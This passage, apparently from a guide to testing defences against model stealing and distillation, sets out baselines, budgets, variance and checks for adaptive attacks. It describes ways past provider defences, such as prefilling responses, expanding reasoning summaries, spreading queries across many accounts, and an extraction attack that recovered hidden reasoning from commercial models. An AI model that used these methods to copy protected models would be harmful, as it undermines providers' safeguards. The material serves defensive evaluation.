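| Train a new substitute for every attack | Liu and colleagues do this; Javaheri and colleagues argue for including later training |
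| Report the best result, its variance and the cost to honest users | Allouah and colleagues recommend reporting the costs; taking the best attack comes from evasion research |

### Goal, interface and budget

The attacker's goal determines what to measure. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting the copy's accuracy and fidelity alongside the target's accuracy. A copy with 80% accuracy is nearly as good as a target with 82%, but well short of one with 95%. They also cite experiments in which attackers who copied only some of the target's classes got higher scores than attackers who copied them all with the same number of queries. A tester should therefore also measure the copy's performance on the part of the task an attacker is most likely to want.

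Some attackers train on tasks that the target model writes rather than on its answers. Anthropic describes developers who used its models to generate tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks. To test a defence against them, a tester would compare a model trained on those tasks with one trained on tasks from elsewhere.

The test should also use the same interface as the real product. Some providers let customers write the first words of the model's response. When Libon and colleagues used this feature to start every response with "First", the copy's accuracy under antidistillation sampling rose by about 5 percentage points. A sensible first word made the rest of the text much less noisy. Anthropic has removed the feature from its recent models, but DeepSeek still offers it, so the same defence would not protect the two services equally.

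The query budget should include every query the attacker sends, including those used to identify the defence or to label data for choosing between copies. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that queries are only part of an attack's cost, because the attacker also pays to train the copy and search for good settings. Libon and colleagues suggest setting budgets by what attackers could afford compared with their next-best alternative, such as training a similar model from scratch. They treat the attacker's own computing as free because the provider can't limit it. Its cost is still worth reporting, since reinforcement learning may cost more than the queries.

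For defences that make answers worse, Libon and colleagues also propose a budget based on honest use. If a customer has to retry until the answer is right, the attacker should get at least as many attempts. With a probability $p_i$ of a correct answer to prompt $i$ on each attempt, the budget for $D$ prompts is

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{p_i}.$$

Suppose a defended model always solves half of 5,000 prompts and solves the other half 25% of the time. Its accuracy is 62.5%, but a customer needs an average of 2.5 attempts per prompt to get a correct answer, so the attacker gets 12,500 queries. In the experiments on antidistillation sampling, a budget set this way almost completely restored the copy's accuracy at the stronger settings. At the three weakest settings, two queries per prompt were nearly enough. These attackers resubmitted prompts that had received wrong answers, which requires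 knowing the right ones.

### A model built without the target

An attack on the undefended target shows how good a copy the attacker could make without the defence. It should use the same data, budget and training method as the attacks on the defended target. Oliynyk and colleagues also recommend checking the attacker's data for overlap with the target's training or test data, because overlap could make the attack look more effective than it is.

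The test also needs a baseline model built without the target's answers. The attacker should have the same starting model, data and computing power as in the real attack, and could use the query budget to buy human labels or another provider's answers. This baseline shows how much of the copy's quality the attacker could have achieved without the target.

Libon and colleagues deleted the repetitive passages from text produced with antidistillation sampling. Copies trained on the remaining text did better than the attacker's starting model at every setting where the target kept at least 70% accuracy. Before the deletion, training on the text had seemed to make the attacker's model worse at the stronger settings. Javaheri and colleagues used a more demanding baseline, a model that had received reinforcement learning but no stolen text.

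Let $U$ be the accuracy of the best copy of the undefended target, $D$ that of the best copy of the defended one, and $B$ that of the best model built without the target. If $U$ is greater than $B$, the defence removes this share of what the attacker gains by querying:

$$\frac{U - \max(D, B)}{U - B}.$$

The formula uses the maximum because an attacker can always discard the answers and keep the model built without them. The same formula works for fidelity, since independently trained models also agree with the target on many inputs. If $U$ and $B$ are close, small errors can change the share greatly, so a tester should report all three figures along with the share.

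### Attacking each assumption

A tester can find a defence's assumptions by asking what the attacker must do, or fail to do, for the defence to work. For example, altered confidence scores protect a classifier only if the attacker uses the scores, cannot average the alteration away and cannot restore the original values. The tester can then design an attack to break each condition, starting with the easiest, which is to keep only the top label. The comparison should also include ordinary attacks, because the best attack may be one that ignores the defence.

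Oliynyk and colleagues recommend removing the parts of an attack one at a time to see what each contributes. Doing the same to a defence would show which part provides the protection and therefore where to attack.

Every attack then needs a newly trained substitute, and the tester should measure it after all the training a real attacker would do. Javaheri and colleagues showed why using another common defence, which replaces a model's full reasoning with a summary. They had a small model expand the summaries and final answers into full solutions, then trained a copy on those. On harder mathematics problems, this copy was less accurate than one trained on the original reasoning, but the gap essentially disappeared after reinforcement learning. Testing only after the copying stage would have overstated the protection that summaries provide. The copies in these experiments had at most 3 billion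 parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A provider alters the confidence scores of an image classifier but leaves the top label unchanged. Each attacker has the same images, computing power and query budget.

| Attacker's model | Accuracy | Loss compared with the undefended copy |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the undefended target | 85% | – |
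| Built without the target | 70% | 15 points |
| Standard attack on the defended target | 60% | 25 points |
| Hard labels only | 80% | 5 points |
| Restored scores | 83% | 2 points |

If the designers ran only the standard attack, they would report that the defence lowers the attacker's result by 25 points. But a rational attacker wouldn't use the 60% model, because ignoring the target gives 70%. The designers can therefore tell, before anyone tries an adaptive attack, that the defence can lower the attacker's result by at most 15 points.

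Keeping only the top label reduces the loss to 5 points, and restoring the scores reduces it to 2. Querying the undefended target gained the attacker 15 points, so the defence removes about 13% of that gain. A better attack could reduce the loss further. In real results for antidistillation sampling on GSM8K, an apparent loss of 23 points similarly shrank to 5.

### Variance and the cost to customers

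The difference between 85% and 83% in the example may be due to chance. If each accuracy were an average of three training runs with a standard error of 1 point, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the data would be consistent with a defence that does nothing. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.5 points would take about 24 runs for each of the two copies.

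On GSM8K, the reweighting attack by Allouah and colleagues did about 2 points better against antidistillation sampling than against Product-of-Experts. The two results had standard errors of 1.5 and 1.2 points over three runs, so the difference is about as large as its own standard error and doesn't show which defence is stronger.

Choosing the best of many attacks also biases the result upward. If ten attacks are equally good and each result has a standard error of 1 point, the highest result will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The tester can avoid this by using one set of data to choose the attack, then repeating the attack with new training runs and measuring it on different data.

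A test should report the harm to honest users alongside the copy's accuracy, because many defences can make the copy less accurate by harming those users more. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) distinguishes defences that keep the top class unchanged from those that accept some loss of accuracy, where altering the predictions more gives more security. Comparing one defence at a mild setting with another at a severe one is a poor way to tell which is better. A tester can instead run each at several strengths and compare them at settings that harm honest users equally. An average may also hide much greater harm to customers with unusual inputs.

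For text, Allouah and colleagues measured running time and the quality of the reasoning as well as accuracy. A language model scored each solution from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could identify and check the steps. A person also rated 30 solutions without knowing which defence had produced them, and the two sets of scores differed by 0.4 points on average. This is reassuring, although 30 is a small sample.

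### Measures for each family of defence

Copy quality matters for every defence, but the conditions under which to measure it differ.

| Family | What to measure | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Query detector | Best copy at a fixed detection rate and false-alarm rate | Wrongly blocked accounts |
| Output perturbation | Best copy at a fixed loss of answer quality | Wrong answers or misleading scores |
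| Anti-distillation | Best copy after all training, at a fixed loss of text quality | Worse reasoning and longer waits |
| Ownership test | Best copy that the test fails to identify | Innocent developers accused |
| Proof of work | Attacker's computing for a copy of a given quality | Extra computing and delay |

For a detector, the tester first sets the threshold so that it flags at most a share $\alpha$ of honest customers. The attacker then accepts at most a probability $\beta$ of being caught. If $S(A)$ is the quality of the copy from attack $A$, the result to report is

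$$\max_A \; S(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(A \text{ is caught}) \le \beta.$$

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate must cover the same period. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of windows and the windows are independent, a customer whose traffic fills 20 windows has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If the provider blocks accounts only after an alarm, the tester should let the attacker train on the answers received before the block.

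Liu and colleagues set each detector's threshold on one part of the honest traffic and tested it on the rest. The MMD detector and SEAT recognised queries from an attack that generates its own, but largely missed an attack that took its queries from a pool of ordinary prompts. A detector tested only against the first attack would look much better than it is.

The sample of honest traffic should also be varied, since the Frontier Model Forum notes that people use common distillation methods for benign reasons too. The attack traffic should include coordinated accounts. Anthropic describes a prompt that looks harmless alone but arrived in tens of thousands of variations across hundreds of accounts. Testers should state how many accounts the attacker has and whether the detector can compare them.

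For an ownership test, the tester sets the threshold using independent models, including some from the same family as the target. The tester must then confirm that the unaltered copy scores above the threshold before looking for the best copy that scores below it.

What the attacker knows also affects how to count successes. Suppose an attacker trains five equally accurate copies and the test misses one of them. An attacker with the secret key can find that copy and use it, but one without the key has to pick at random and has only a 20% chance of escaping detection. An attacker doesn't need the key to choose the most accurate copy, because some labelled data is enough to measure accuracy.

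### Combined defences

Providers are likely to use several defences together, but a tester can't work out their joint effect by testing each one separately and adding up the results. Suppose a detector blocks the attacker after 9,000 queries, and random noise makes 30% of a two-class model's labels wrong. An attacker who repeats each query nine times, as in the earlier example, gets labels for only 1,000 images, with about 90% of them correct. Either defence alone would leave the attacker with many more usable labels.

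Other combinations may add almost nothing. For example, three ways of altering confidence scores fail against an attacker who keeps only the top label. One defence may even weaken another, as it would if rewriting a model's reasoning removed a watermark from it. Allouah and colleagues note that a provider could apply Product-of-Experts and then rewrite the text, but they didn't test the combination. Libon and colleagues also left open how antidistillation sampling would interact with summaries.

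A test of several defences together should give the attacker one budget to get past them all, and should add up everything customers lose. It should also repeat the attacks with each defence switched off in turn. With three defences, that makes five conditions, including the full set and the undefended target, while testing every combination would take eight. The attacker should adapt again in each condition, because the best attack on the full set may work poorly when a defence is missing. If removing a defence doesn't change how good the attacker's best copy is, that defence may be making the service worse for customers without adding protection.

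### Telling a failed attack from a strong defence

Defensive distillation, an early evasion defence, shows how easily a tester can confuse the two. It trained a network on another network's softened outputs, and standard attacks then found few adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced this to unusually large raw scores entering the step that converts them into probabilities. They found the network no harder to fool than an unprotected one. After scaling the scores down and making two other small changes, they fooled it on 96.4% of digit images by altering 4.7% of the pixels on average.

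*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) calls such failures gradient masking, a term closely related to the obfuscated gradients described earlier. The paper tested a revised defence with attacks prepared on both defended and undefended substitute models, so that the search did not depend on the defended model's gradients.

Extraction needs its own checks, and the following ones are inferred from the evasion guidelines:

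- Against the undefended target, the attack should produce a copy about as good as published attacks do under the same conditions.
- As the tester weakens the defence towards zero, the copy's quality should return to the undefended level.
- If the tester gives the attacker the original answers in place of the altered ones, the attack should succeed. If it doesn't, the fault lies in the training.
- A larger query budget should not make the attacker's best copy worse, since the attacker can ignore the extra answers.
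- The copy should not be worse than a model built without the target.

Some published results fail the check on query budgets. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, two attacks produced copies with much lower fidelity when the budget reached 10,000 queries. An attacker who noticed this would train on fewer answers or change the training settings, so the result at 10,000 queries understates what an attacker could achieve with that budget. An attack that passes all the checks may still be weak.

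### What outside testers need

A published description is rarely enough for another team to repeat a test. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend releasing the code with instructions for recreating the results. To repeat a test of a defence, other teams also need the target model with and without protection, the thresholds, and the data used to set them. Secret keys can stay private if the code lets testers generate their own. Releasing the trained substitute models would let others measure them again without retraining them.

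A company may be unwilling to release its model, but it could let testers query a fixed version, give them permission to attack it, and describe the defence to them. The testers would also need a way to get the model's answers to the same queries without the defence. If the defence is a detector, the company would have to report which queries raised alarms and how often honest customers' queries did so.

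Javaheri and colleagues had no such help. To measure how much protection summaries give, they needed the full reasoning of commercial models, which they got from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini with an extraction attack. Google had already blocked that attack on its Gemini models, so the researchers could train a copy on Gemini's summaries but had no unprotected version to compare it with. They disclosed their results to all three providers, who agreed to publication. They also released their code, except for the part that extracts hidden reasoning.
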